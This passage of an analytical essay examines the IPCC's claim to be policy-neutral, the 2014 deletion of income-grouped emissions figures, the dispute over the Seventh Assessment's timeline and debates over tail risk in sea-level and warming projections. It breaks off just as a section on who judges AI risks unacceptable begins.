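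Pachauri warned against "policy prescriptive territory" in his 2003 speech. According to IISD (2010), the IPCC stated in February 2010 that it aimed to provide policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive information. The panel faced public criticism that year for errors in its 2007 report. A 2013 text, quoted by Mahony in *Policy Relevance and Neutrality*, went further and described the panel's work as "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". Panels that assess AI have since adopted similar wording.

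The phrase "policy-relevant but not prescriptive" conflates three demands: to recommend nothing, to stay neutral between policies, and to make no value judgments. Some of these are much harder to meet than others.

The IPCC can avoid recommending policies. Its 2014 summary on mitigation states that the report "does not recommend any particular option for mitigation". Saudi Arabia and China had asked for such a sentence, while Switzerland, Tanzania and Norway thought it superfluous. Authors can avoid making recommendations by writing conditional statements, as they did in the 2018 report. At the Berlin session that approved the 2014 summary, several developing countries wanted to delete a reference to emission cuts of 40–70% by 2050, which they considered prescriptive. Developed countries answered that the numbers only described a range of scenarios. The numbers stayed, attached to scenarios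 that end the century at about 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide equivalent.

Assessors cannot avoid all value judgments, as *Cartography of pathways* (Edenhofer and Kowarsch, 2015) explains. Ottmar Edenhofer, an economist, co-chaired Working Group III for the 2014 report, and Martin Kowarsch is a philosopher. They point out that assessors rely on words such as "risk", "vulnerability", "efficiency" and "development", which both describe and evaluate a situation. Researchers also have to decide how much evidence is enough, and according to what philosophers call the argument from inductive risk, that depends on the consequences of being wrong. A chemist, for example, should want stronger evidence before declaring a well safe to drink from than before ordering another test, because a mistake in the first case could kill someone.

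The choice of a unit can also involve a hidden value judgment. The 2014 summary adds up greenhouse gases by comparing how much each would warm the world over 100 years. Methane traps a lot of heat but soon breaks down, so a shorter period would make it count for more. Brazil wanted a footnote saying that the choice of measure and period "involves explicit or implicit value judgments", wording Working Group I had already used. After objections, delegates settled on a footnote about "limitations and uncertainties". An author explained that another measure might change the exact number but not the trend. That is a good reason to keep the calculation, but the choice of 100 years is still a value judgment.

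Neutrality between policies is harder to assess because the word is ambiguous. Authors can judge every policy by the same standards, but they cannot ensure that their findings leave every policy equally attractive. If a subsidy for biofuels has raised emissions, an accurate report will count against it. Sometimes neutrality is only a matter of appearance. A draft of the 2014 embers diagram addressed the 1.5 and 2 °C limits more closely than earlier versions had. Mahony reports that the United Kingdom, supported by Slovenia, proposed removing the draft's dotted lines "so as to appear scientifically neutral", although this would not have changed the risk at any temperature.

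### Four figures deleted in Berlin

Governments met in Berlin in April 2014 to approve the mitigation summary. The draft used a World Bank classification to sort countries into four income groups, and showed each group's emissions and how fast they were growing. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) describes three days of argument about this in a smaller negotiating group.

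The authors said that income explained emissions better than any other indicator they had assessed, and that researchers used it widely. They chose four groups because that number made countries within each group as alike, and the groups as different from one another, as possible. One co-chair warned that leaving the results out would damage the IPCC's scientific credibility.

Several developing countries objected that a World Bank classification was irrelevant to climate change, that sorting countries by income at one moment biased the results, and that income did not "capture history". Some said that "science has been manipulated for political purposes". They proposed other groupings, including developed and developing countries, five world regions, and Annex I, the convention's list of countries with heavier obligations. The authors replied that these groupings would give readers little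 information and would hide the poorest countries, whose emissions remained low.

Supporters of the income groups offered a footnote saying the groups had no meaning outside the report, but opponents considered it insufficient. On the last day the authors removed the word "income" from everything except a note on methods, but that didn't settle the dispute either. Delegates then deleted all three figures that used income groups and a fourth that showed emissions by region. They also deleted the accompanying text, because the authors saw no value in phrases such as "some other countries".

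The Bulletin does not name the countries that opposed the income groups in the smaller meeting, but it reports that China, India, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Egypt objected when one country then proposed that the summary at least refer readers to the chapters behind the deleted passages. The United States, Slovenia, Norway, France and Canada wanted to keep the references already in the draft, but delegates removed those as well. Germany also failed to restore a sentence from an earlier draft saying that ten countries produced about 70% of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry.

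RealClimate (2014) noted that the figures remain in the chapters and the Technical Summary, where governments cannot edit them. But the Center for American Progress, a US think tank that compared the approved Summary for Policymakers with a leaked draft, pointed out that this summary is the most visible part of the report.

### Why it mattered how the data were grouped

One of the deleted figures showed that emissions from upper-middle-income countries, including China and Brazil, had risen over the previous decade while those of high-income countries had stagnated. Governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and opponents of the income groups said openly that negotiators would draw on the summary. The convention's 1992 list grouped China and Brazil with the poorest countries in Africa, but the income groups put them in a separate category with fast-growing emissions.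 Newspaper reports cited by Gupta in *IPCC author slams report, especially summary* said developing countries feared that the graphs would give an opening to industrialised countries, which they hold historically responsible for climate change.

Both ways of grouping countries can be accurate. Emissions growth over the past decade draws attention to China, while total emissions since the industrial revolution draw attention to Europe and North America. The authors had a sound statistical case for grouping by income if the question is what explains emissions today, but their opponents were asking who had caused the build-up of greenhouse gases. Researchers can answer either question with data, but which one belongs in a short summary depends on what readers think matters for sharing the burden.

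The deletion was not neutral either, because it helped countries that preferred not to have their recent emissions on display. It also removed a figure showing how little the poorest countries emit, and Madagascar was among the governments that expressed concern about the decision. Even large exporters lost a useful figure, which counted emissions both where they occur and where people consume the goods. If a factory in China emits a tonne of carbon dioxide making washing machines for German households, the first method assigns the tonne to China and the second to Germany.

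Under the IPCC's principles, if governments cannot reach consensus on a report, differing views "shall be explained and, upon request, recorded", and scientific differences should be represented in the document itself where appropriate. Delegates could therefore have kept the figures and added a note that some governments rejected the grouping. Instead, the summary omitted both the data and the disagreement.

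Governments cut more than the income groups. *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (Stavins, 2014) describes the week from an author's perspective. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who shared responsibility for the chapter on international cooperation, wrote in a later post, Resources' *Understanding the IPCC*, that governments deleted much of his section because it conflicted with their negotiating positions, not because they doubted the science. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, he later said that about 75% of the original text was lost and that he gave in because refusing would have caused the whole document to fail.

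Chris Field, who co-chaired Working Group II, rejected the idea that approval fundamentally distorts a summary. He called the text "one-hundred percent consistent with the science", though he admitted that some sentences had become like Christmas trees hung with qualifications. He and Stavins could both be right, because a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out what its authors considered most important.

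In July, participants discussed the session in the journal *Science*, whose editors asked whether the Summary for Policymakers had become a summary *by* policymakers. Edenhofer said it had not, according to PIK's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), though he would have liked agreement on more material, especially on how past climate policies had worked. He thought that changing the panel's procedures would not solve the main problem, "the entanglements of facts and values". David Victor and his colleagues wrote about the country groupings in "Getting serious about categorizing countries", as did Navroz Dubash and his colleagues in "Political implications of data presentation".

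### Keep values out, map them, or admit to steering?

Many scientists respond to such disputes by trying harder to keep facts and values apart. In *Value-Free yet Policy-Relevant?*, Gundersen interviewed climate scientists who had written for the IPCC and found support for this ideal. Its defenders answer the argument from inductive risk by saying that the chemist can report a 3% chance of contamination and let the villagers decide whether to drink, rather than declare the well safe or unsafe.

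That works when the probability is easy to establish and hard to misread. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* argues that climate science does not meet those conditions, because researchers' choices of method add uncertainty to the probabilities themselves and because people may misunderstand or manipulate the results. Frisch (2020), in *Uncertainties, Values, and Climate Targets*, objects on moral grounds that scientists who hedge to avoid a value judgment are shirking their duty to offer their scientific judgment. Better probabilities would not have helped much in Berlin, where the argument was mainly about how to group the emissions rather than how uncertain they were.

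Edenhofer and Kowarsch want assessors to explore several policies and the values behind each. They compare scientists to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators. Drawing on the philosopher John Dewey, they argue that nobody can judge a goal properly before seeing what it takes to reach it.

In their hypothetical example, a government wants to limit warming to 2 °C at the lowest cost, and chooses carbon taxes and subsidies for renewable energy. These lead to a large increase in bioenergy. The assessors then find that growing the crops releases carbon from the soil and raises food prices. The government now has to add food security to its goals, and may even reconsider the 2 °C limit. Under a strict division of labour, in which politicians fix the goal and scientists look for the means, nobody would have the job of reconsidering the goal.

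In Edenhofer and Kowarsch's model, researchers and the people affected first define the problem, or set out competing definitions if they disagree. Researchers then trace the consequences of several policies, including side effects, and publish them with the assumptions and values each policy involves. The public debates the options and politicians choose. Later, researchers check what the chosen policy did and use the findings in the next assessment. Edenhofer and Kowarsch suggest the IPCC could describe the world at 1.5, 2 and 3.5 °C of warming in this way. They say Working Group III already followed the model to some extent in 2014, when it compared different levels of ambition and added a chapter on ethics.

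The rule is weakest where the IPCC decides which policy routes to map. Edenhofer and Kowarsch acknowledge this, quoting the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's remark that defining the alternatives is "the supreme instrument of power". Mahony reports Silke Beck and Jeroen Oomen's argument that the IPCC has acted as a "corridor-maker" as well as a mapmaker. The IPCC's pathways come largely from economic models, so policies that do poorly in them, or that question economic growth, may never appear. Technologies that do well in the models can gain unearned credibility, a concern also raised about carbon removal in the 2018 report. After the 2014 report included many pathways that relied on energy crops with carbon burial, the technique increasingly appeared in national plans.

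Edenhofer and Kowarsch propose to guard against bias by involving policymakers and others in choosing the pathways. But policymakers removed the figures in Berlin, and Edenhofer and Kowarsch themselves expect many governments to resist any evaluation of their past policies. A student thesis, *Climate science advice and values*, adds that the argument from inductive risk still applies when scientists leave the final choice to politicians, because the scientists have already judged how much evidence to require for each option.

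Other scholars conclude that the IPCC should stop claiming to be neutral. The philosophers Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown argued in 2017 that "policy-neutral" has many possible meanings and that the resulting misunderstandings have damaged the panel's credibility. According to Mahony, they consider "non-prescriptive" a better description of the panel's task. Their companion paper, *The Disconnect Problem, Scientific Authority, and Climate Policy*, argues that a public institution like science has to give up some autonomy in exchange for authority, so a body that wants its findings to carry weight in politics cannot expect to be fully independent of politics.

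Plenty of evidence suggests that the IPCC steers policy without recommending any. De Pryck notes in *Governmental Approval* that governments can define a report's mandate and suggest its questions when they approve the outline, years before any dispute over the summary. Elabbar (2023) compares assessors with museum curators, whose choice of what to exhibit affects what visitors learn even if every label is correct. Geden (2025) uses the term "de facto governance" for the way the panel's practices shape both research and the setting in which governments negotiate.

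However, the authors can admit to influence and still not know how to use it. *A (Consequence-Oriented) critique of the argument from inductive risk* objects that scientists who took social consequences into account would have to frame society's decisions and assess all their effects, which nobody should ask them to do. In practice, if every choice of category is political, a delegation can also call any figure it dislikes political and demand its removal. Opponents of the income groups made a similar argument when they said the IPCC should focus on science, not politics.

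That danger is a reason to be specific about what the rule forbids. A ban on recommendations is clear enough to enforce, and authors can obey it while disclosing the value judgments they have made. Neutrality is too vague to enforce, and delegates in Berlin mostly used it as a respectable ground for objecting. Mapmaking would also have been a better way to handle the income dispute than deletion. The summary could have shown the same emissions by income, by region and by total since 1750, and explained which question each grouping helps answer. It would have been longer, and the authors would have had to accept groupings they considered less informative, but what readers noticed would not have depended on a single grouping.

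### Is there a neutral publication date?

The same problem has arisen in the Seventh Assessment, before there is any text to dispute. Governments opened the cycle in July 2023 and then failed at six consecutive sessions, in Istanbul, Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima, Bangkok and Addis Ababa, to agree on dates for the three working group reports. The dates matter because the second global stocktake ends at the climate conference in late 2028, and its conclusions are supposed to guide the next round of national targets and decisions about climate finance.

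The four schedules that remained at the end of the October meeting in Addis Ababa, as listed by Bomzan, differ very little on the physical science:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

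The dispute is therefore about the reports on impacts and mitigation, which bear most directly on who needs help and who should cut emissions. No option would deliver these two reports before the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, but options 1 and 4 would deliver both in time for the conference.

Many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports in 2028 so that the stocktake, a review of climate action, can draw on the latest science (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*). A Pacific island envoy told Carbon Brief that the delay was a "travesty" because people at home needed the science to save lives. In Carbon Brief's April account, one expert warned that missing the stocktake would be a major break with the past, and that opponents would use it to weaken the Paris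 Agreement.

China, India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have resisted a schedule built around the 2028 conference. They say a later date would give countries longer to review drafts, protect scientific rigour, let researchers fill gaps and allow more countries to take part. The IPCC selected its authors only in August 2025, which leaves them less than three years. Bomzan also describes a concern that fitting the reports to the stocktake would amount to "politicising" climate science.

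The point about workload is fair, since a small ministry may have only a few people to read thousands of pages. But the least developed countries, which have the fewest reviewers, are asking for the faster schedule. The complaint about politicising is weaker, because the IPCC's principles direct it to support the climate convention's process, and timing a report for one of its reviews is part of that job. A later date would also have political effects, because governments would complete the review without the new findings on impacts and mitigation.

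In January 2026 President Trump ordered his administration to withdraw from the IPCC, the climate convention and dozens of other international bodies. The United States had written more comments than any other government on the IPCC's 2007 chapter about key vulnerabilities. Under the panel's principles, participation is open to all members of the United Nations and the World Meteorological Organization, so a later administration could return.

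In April the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, said that publishing all the reports by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. The Addis Ababa meeting ended without that decision or a budget for the rest of the cycle. In December governments settled the budget for 2027 but not the dates, and Carbon Brief has heard that the decision authorises work only up to the March meeting. If Skea is right, the delay has ruled out the faster schedules, although governments never decided against them. They may not have needed consensus to decide, because the IPCC's principles let the panel settle procedural questions under the World Meteorological Organization's regulations, which provide for voting.

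## Did the consensus reports understate catastrophic outcomes?

The IPCC's central estimates have mostly held up well. The more serious criticism is that the IPCC paid too little attention to tail risk, the risk from outcomes that are unlikely but extremely harmful. This criticism is correct for the sea-level projections in the 2007 report, which left out rapid ice loss because its authors could not agree on a number for it. It is harder to prove for the reports as a whole, because the IPCC also relied heavily on an emissions scenario that many researchers now consider implausibly high.

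An accurate forecast can still be a poor guide to risk. If a river has a 5% chance of flooding this year, someone who predicts no flood will probably be right, but a family deciding whether to buy insurance needs to know about that 5%. The IPCC accepts this in principle, since it can classify a risk as "key" because of its magnitude, even if it isn't probable.

### The 2007 sea-level range

In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres between 1980–1999 and 2090–2099. That span runs from the bottom of the range for the coolest emissions scenario to the top of the range for the warmest. According to a heading in the table, the numbers excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow".

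An ice sheet can lose ice when its surface melts or when its glaciers slide faster into the sea, for example after a floating ice shelf that held them back breaks up. In 2007, models could calculate the melting but not the faster sliding. The climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf, writing on RealClimate (2007), showed how this affected the best estimate of sea level rise for the warmest scenario. Expanding seawater added 28 cm and mountain glaciers 12 cm. Changes at the surface of the ice sheets subtracted 3 cm, because in the models Antarctica gained more ice from snowfall than Greenland lost. Faster ice flow added 3 cm. The ice sheets therefore made no net contribution to the total of 40 cm, although Greenland's ice alone could raise the sea by about 7 metres.

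The IPCC got the 3 cm for ice flow by assuming that the ice loss it attributed to faster flow in 1993–2003 would continue unchanged. It estimated that the sea would rise 2 cm less if the speed-up proved temporary, and that the top of the range would be 10 to 20 cm higher if ice flow increased in step with temperature. In its summary, the IPCC warned that "larger values cannot be excluded". It said it could not judge how likely these alternatives were.

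Many journalists overlooked the warning and reported that the IPCC had cut its worst case from 88 cm in 2001 to 59 cm in 2007. Rahmstorf explained why the two numbers were not comparable. The 88 cm included 18 cm for uncertainty about ice on land, which the 2007 report covered in its text instead of its table. The 2001 range also ran to a slightly later date and used a wider confidence interval. Calculated on the same basis as the 2007 figure, the top of the 2001 range would have been about 62 cm. The expected rise had barely changed, and uncertainty about the ice sheets had grown.

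At the approval session, the German delegation, which included Rahmstorf, proposed removing the placeholder from the table so that readers could see that the range did not account for changes in ice flow. The proposal found no support, partly because the authors could not recalculate the numbers quickly. Rahmstorf also noted that the models had underestimated past sea-level rise, giving 1.2 mm a year for 1961–2003 when the measured rise was 1.8 mm. He concluded that nobody could rule out a rise of more than a metre by 2100.

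### Why the authors gave no number

In 2001 the IPCC considered it very unlikely that the West Antarctic ice sheet would add much to sea level during this century. Observers then saw parts of the ice sheet changing much faster than the models allowed. Using interviews and IPCC documents, O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012) found in *The rapid disintegration of projections* that the earlier consensus broke down mainly because of the new data. The panel's organisation made the breakdown worse, because new teams were writing the chapters and the report's structure had changed. None of the people interviewed about the episode mentioned pressure to agree.

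*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013), a companion study, describes four options the IPCC authors had. They could use the existing models and explain their faults, publish rough estimates from simpler methods, present their range as a probable minimum, or hold ice flow constant and say so. They chose the last. The rough estimates were only just appearing and had not been peer reviewed, and several authors told interviewers they had made the best judgment possible at the time.

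Susan Solomon, who co-chaired Working Group I, and her colleagues also defended the report by saying it had openly stated the lack of consensus, according to Skeptical Science, a website about climate research. The report did state this, but IPCC authors handled disagreement differently elsewhere. O'Reilly and colleagues note that the same report showed the full spread of competing estimates for climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet eventually warms if carbon dioxide doubles. Working Group II even gave a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution to sea level. Judith Curry, a climatologist who has often criticised the IPCC for overconfidence, took a similar view in *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012), where she wrote that she would include every plausible scenario, even back-of-the-envelope ones, with a rough statement of likelihood where possible.

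The easiest improvement would have been to present the range as a probable minimum, which needed no new research. The report's own alternatives supported this, because its assumption about ice flow could have made the estimates about 2 cm too high or 10 to 20 cm or more too low.

### Later projections and the measured rise

Garner, Weiss and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections*, collected 74 studies published since 1983 and set them beside the IPCC's own figures:

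| IPCC report | Projected rise by about 2100, in metres | What the range covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 0.31–1.10 | Extremes across the scenarios |
| 1995 | 0.13–0.94 | Extremes across the scenarios |
| 2001 | 0.09–0.88 | Extremes across the scenarios |
| 2007 | 0.18–0.59 | 5–95% ranges across the scenarios, without rapid ice flow |
| 2013 | 0.26–0.82 | "Likely" ranges across the scenarios |

In studies that gave several estimates of sea-level rise, the upper estimates ranged from 1.3 to 1.8 metres in the 1980s and from 0.6 to 0.9 metres by 2007. Since 2013 they have ranged from 0.5 to 2.5 metres. Garner and colleagues suggest that the narrowing before 2007 was premature, since it came just before scientists saw the ice sheets change.

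For high emissions, most individual studies give upper estimates of sea-level rise that exceed the IPCC's, partly because they define "upper" differently. The IPCC's 2013 report gave a "likely" range, which can leave a chance of about 17% that the sea will rise further than its upper end. Many other researchers report the level that the sea has only a 5% chance of exceeding. These two numbers can differ a great deal even when the scientists agree completely. A coastal planner who treats the top of a "likely" range as the worst case therefore accepts up to about a one-in-six chance of something worse.

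Measured sea-level rise, however, has been close to what the IPCC projected. Two researchers at Tulane University compared three decades of satellite data with projections from the mid-1990s, and the university's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* quotes one of them as "quite amazed" by the match. heise online's *Climate change* reports that the sea rose 9 cm, compared with a most likely value of 8 cm in the IPCC's second assessment. The IPCC had underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by 2 cm, so an overestimate elsewhere must have cancelled about half of the error. Camargo, in *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, found that regional projections agreed with filtered satellite data over 96% of the ocean's area.

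These comparisons are good evidence that the central projections were sound. They can't show whether the IPCC gave the extremes enough attention, because we would expect thirty years of moderate sea-level rise whether West Antarctica stays stable or starts to disintegrate in 2070.

### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse and colleagues think the 2007 range is one example of a wider bias. They argue that scientists demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one, and call this "erring on the side of least drama". A general fear of being wrong would produce errors in both directions, so they suggest scientists fear overestimating more than underestimating. They attribute this to colleagues and critics associating restraint with objectivity.

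Their evidence came from earlier comparisons of IPCC projections with observations, and from interviews with ozone and ice-sheet scientists between 2008 and 2011. The comparisons showed that sea level rose 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006, although the 2001 report had projected less than 2 mm. Arctic summer ice shrank faster than in any of the models the IPCC assessed in 2007. No IPCC projection had yet included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. However, the IPCC's statements on hurricanes were close to those of other experts, and its 1990 report had overpredicted warming.

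The interviews suggest how a bias towards understatement could arise. In February 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told the interviewers that scientists' best guesses about future climate change were often worse than what the IPCC published. Neil Harris, who contributed to two IPCC reports, said that each report had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities.

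This makes the bias plausible but doesn't measure it. The comparisons that Brysse and colleagues reviewed use overlapping data and cover only a few subjects. Ordinary technical limits can also produce errors in one direction, since a model that omits thawing permafrost will underestimate warming even if the scientists who built it aren't cautious. Scientists who reviewed a newspaper article on the subject for Science Feedback disputed the broader claim that their field had got climate change badly wrong. One of them, Alexis Berg of Harvard, said climate scientists had been making broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s.

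### Counting the degrees

By 2022 the complaint covered the whole range of possible catastrophes, not just ice. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) called the possibility of worldwide societal collapse or human extinction "a dangerously underexplored topic". They defined a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population and severe disruption of systems such as food supply, and admitted that the one-quarter figure was partly arbitrary.

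They had four reasons for concern, different from the IPCC's five. Climate change played a part in the collapse of some past societies and in all five mass extinctions. It could set off other disasters, such as wars. It could strain food, water and finance at once, until they fail together. It could also leave people unable to recover from a separate catastrophe, such as a nuclear war. These dangers can grow quickly with warming. In the four main maize-producing regions, for example, the yearly chance of losing more than a tenth of production rises from 7% at 2 °C of warming to 86% at 4 °C.

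As evidence that research had neglected such outcomes, Kemp and colleagues cited counts of the temperatures mentioned in IPCC reports. Florian Jehn, working with Kemp and others, had searched the reports by computer and compared the counts with the probability of each level of warming. According to the estimate they used, there would be about a two-thirds chance of warming of 3 °C or more if greenhouse gases reached the equivalent of 700 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Just over 10% of the temperature mentions in the reports of 2013 to 2019 were of 3 °C or more. In a later count, mentions in the first four assessments were split roughly equally between warming above and below 2 °C, but only 14% of those in the sixth were above 2 °C.

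Much of this shift probably reflects the Paris Agreement, since governments had asked for a report on 1.5 °C and authors often repeat the official goals. But leaving out that report changed the result only slightly. The method has bigger problems. The probabilities were based on high greenhouse gas concentrations, and expected emissions have since fallen. A search for temperatures also misses studies that describe a hot future by the name of its emissions scenario. And how often a temperature appears is a poor measure of how thoroughly researchers have studied it.

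### When the tail outweighs everything else

Unlikely outcomes could deserve more attention than their probability suggests if they are harmful enough. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman gave the best-known version of this argument in 2009 and called it the "dismal theorem". BloombergQuint's *Why Alarm Over Climate Change Is Not Alarmism*, by his co-author on a later book, concludes from it that low-probability, high-impact risks "may well dwarf all else".

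Economists calculate expected loss by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding up the results. Whether the worst outcomes dominate the sum depends on how fast probability falls compared with how fast the loss grows as severity increases.

If the probabilities for eventual warming follow a bell curve centred on 3 °C, with a 2.3% chance of more than 6 °C, the chance of exceeding 12 °C is about one in a billion. If the curve instead has a fat tail, with the same 2.3% chance at 6 °C but the probability of exceeding any higher temperature falling only in inverse proportion to the cube of that temperature, the chance of exceeding 12 °C is about one in 350. These estimates differ by a factor of almost three million, and we have hardly any evidence at 12 °C to choose between them. Weitzman argued that a fat tail is the natural result of knowing so little. We have only one planet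 and a few past episodes to learn from, so we are unsure how wide the bell curve is, and averaging over many possible widths produces a fat tail.

He also needed to assume that the harm to wellbeing grows without limit as people's consumption approaches zero. With η = 2 in the formula behind equity weighting, each further halving of consumption roughly doubles the loss of wellbeing. If each halving is only a third as likely as the one before, it adds about two thirds as much to the expected loss, and the total stays finite. With a fat tail, where the probability falls with, say, the fourth power of the number of halvings, going from one halving to two divides the probability by 16, but going from ten to eleven divides it by less than 1.5, while the loss still doubles. From there on, every worse outcome adds more than the last, so the expected loss is infinite and no finite price for preventing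 it would be too high.

William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under these conditions. If there is a worst possible loss, however large, the total is finite. Without such a limit, a society would have to spend nearly everything it has on preventing any catastrophe with even a tiny probability, such as a giant asteroid impact, and no society does this. He added that governments can learn as the climate changes and cut emissions faster if the news is bad.

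Nordhaus was right about the infinite total, and Weitzman accepted that an economist could put a ceiling on the loss. But the result then depends on how high the ceiling is, and setting it amounts to putting a price on the survival of civilisation. Weitzman's more modest conclusion is persuasive: a cost-benefit calculation may depend mainly on the part of the curve where there is least data. Learning also helps only if the damage is slow enough to stop, and an ice sheet may already be committed to collapse by the time anyone is sure.

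### The very high emissions scenario

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that researchers should study catastrophes but denied that researchers had neglected them. Their evidence was that roughly half of the scenario mentions in the IPCC's last two reports on impacts refer to the highest emissions scenario, RCP8.5 (SSP5-8.5 in its later version), which implies more than 4 °C of warming by 2100. They wrote that experts now widely consider this scenario implausible because it assumes far higher emissions than current policies imply.

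They considered about 2.1 to 3.5 °C by 2100 a more realistic range for a high-emissions future. Damage estimates for that range run from about 2% to 15% of world output, and people in most countries would still be more than twice as rich as today. They also criticised Kemp and colleagues' estimate that about 2 billion people could live in extremely hot places by 2070, because it used another high scenario, one with heavy coal use and no climate policy.

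In their reply, Kemp and colleagues said that counting scenarios was a poor measure of how well researchers had studied catastrophe, because an emissions scenario describes only what people emit, and the same emissions can lead to very different amounts of warming and damage. They added that most model runs stop at 2100 and so leave out what happens later.

This is the better argument about tail risk, though Burgess and colleagues were right that RCP8.5 exaggerates emissions. A typical RCP8.5 study estimates what would happen if emissions were improbably high and the climate responded roughly as expected. Moderate emissions could also lead to catastrophe if ice sheets, forests or governments respond much worse than expected, and more studies of RCP8.5 would not necessarily reveal that. The IPCC could therefore use an exaggerated emissions scenario and still pay too little attention to catastrophic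 outcomes.

Both sides sometimes overstated their numbers. Kemp and colleagues gave an 18% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 4.5 °C. In the same passage, they quote the IPCC's "likely" range of 2.5 to 4 °C. If that range covers the middle two thirds of the distribution, it leaves only about 17% for everything above 4 °C, which is hard to reconcile with their figure. On the other side, the Breakthrough Institute's *Why I Stopped Being A Climate Catastrophist* says that most estimates of worst-case warming this century are now 3 °C or less, but Burgess and colleagues consider warming of up to 3.5 °C realistic.

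### Low-likelihood outcomes since 2021

The IPCC dealt with extreme outcomes more openly in its 2021 report. For very high emissions, it gave a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100. It added that, because of deep uncertainty about the ice sheets, it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150 (low confidence). A dashed line on the summary's graph shows this possibility. The 2007 report had no such line, although the IPCC knew of similar dangers then. In 2021 the IPCC also described "low-likelihood, high-impact" outcomes as storylines, which set out how an extreme event could unfold without claiming to know its probability. It said that such outcomes belong in a risk assessment.

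Governments have agreed on an outline for the Seventh Assessment's Working Group I report that includes a full chapter on abrupt changes, low-likelihood high-impact events and tipping points. Modellers have also dropped the old very high emissions scenario from the new set because they consider it implausible. These changes should make it easier for readers to tell whether an alarming result comes from extreme emissions or an extreme climate response.

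Recent work on the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm water north and help keep Europe mild, shows why the chapter will be difficult to write. In 2021 the IPCC had medium confidence that the circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100. In early 2025 Jonathan Baker of the UK Met Office and colleagues tested 34 climate models under extreme conditions and found that winds over the Southern Ocean kept a weakened circulation going in all of them. Later that year Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues examined model runs that continue beyond 2100. The northern part of the circulation shut down in 70% of the runs with high emissions and 25% of those with low emissions. The two results are less contradictory than they sound, because the teams looked at different periods and a circulation that Baker's team counts as surviving could be weak enough for Drijfhout's to count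 as shut down.

Research on ice is also mixed. SciTechDaily's *Rethinking the "Doomsday Glacier"* (2024) describes a Dartmouth College modelling study that found a rapid collapse of Antarctica's Thwaites Glacier this century to be highly unlikely, contrary to one of the IPCC's most severe projections. But *Already Too Warm for the Ice Sheets* (2025) examines the last warm period between ice ages, when the sea was probably several metres higher than today, even though the world was only 0.5 to 1.5 °C warmer than in pre-industrial times and the air held much less carbon dioxide than now. The Dartmouth result is reassuring for planning a sea wall to last until 2100, but the ancient sea level matters more when deciding where a city should stand in five hundred years.

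### False alarms and missed warnings

Anyone who decides whether to warn of a catastrophe can make two mistakes: to raise a false alarm, or to say nothing before a real disaster. With the same evidence, reducing the chance of one increases the chance of the other. If a false alarm costs F and a missed warning costs M, the expected cost is lower with a warning whenever the probability of disaster is greater than:

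F / (F + M)

If a false alarm and a missed disaster are equally bad, a scientist should warn when the probability of disaster exceeds 50%. If missing a disaster is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%. Researchers can estimate the probability, but how bad one mistake is relative to the other is a value judgment. This is the argument from inductive risk applied to warnings, and it implies that scientists make a value judgment whether they issue a warning or hold it back.

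False alarms do cause harm. Burgess and colleagues write that mistaken forecasts of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to programmes of forced sterilisation and abortion. They also cite an international survey in which 45% of young people said that thoughts of climate change were harming their daily lives. The forced sterilisations and abortions reflect how governments used the forecasts as much as the errors in them, but someone who issues a warning can't ignore how people may use it. A false alarm can also make the next warning less credible. But Brysse and colleagues ask what scientists are preserving their credibility for if they don't use it to warn people of real dangers.

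Assessors can leave some of this judgment to readers by publishing both a likely range and a poorly understood upper figure, as the IPCC did in 2021. They still have to choose which figures to publish and which to put in the headline. If they headline a single range, they also treat the two mistakes as equally bad for every reader. The owner of a beach café can rebuild after a flood and may reasonably plan for 59 cm. Garner and colleagues give the example of nuclear power plants, whose operators can accept only a very small chance of flooding. For those operators, the most important part of the 2007 projection was the part the IPCC did not quantify.

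## Who decides today which AI risks are unacceptable?

The companies that build the most capable AI models mostly decide how much risk from those models is too much. European Union legislators have banned a short list of AI uses, and members of the US Congress have proposed bills that would let a regulator block dangerous models, but none of these bills has become law. Two international panels assess the evidence. Like the IPCC, they recommend no policy, and they leave it to others to say which AI risks are unacceptable, meaning risks that those entitled to decide have judged nobody should take.

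### The International AI Safety Report

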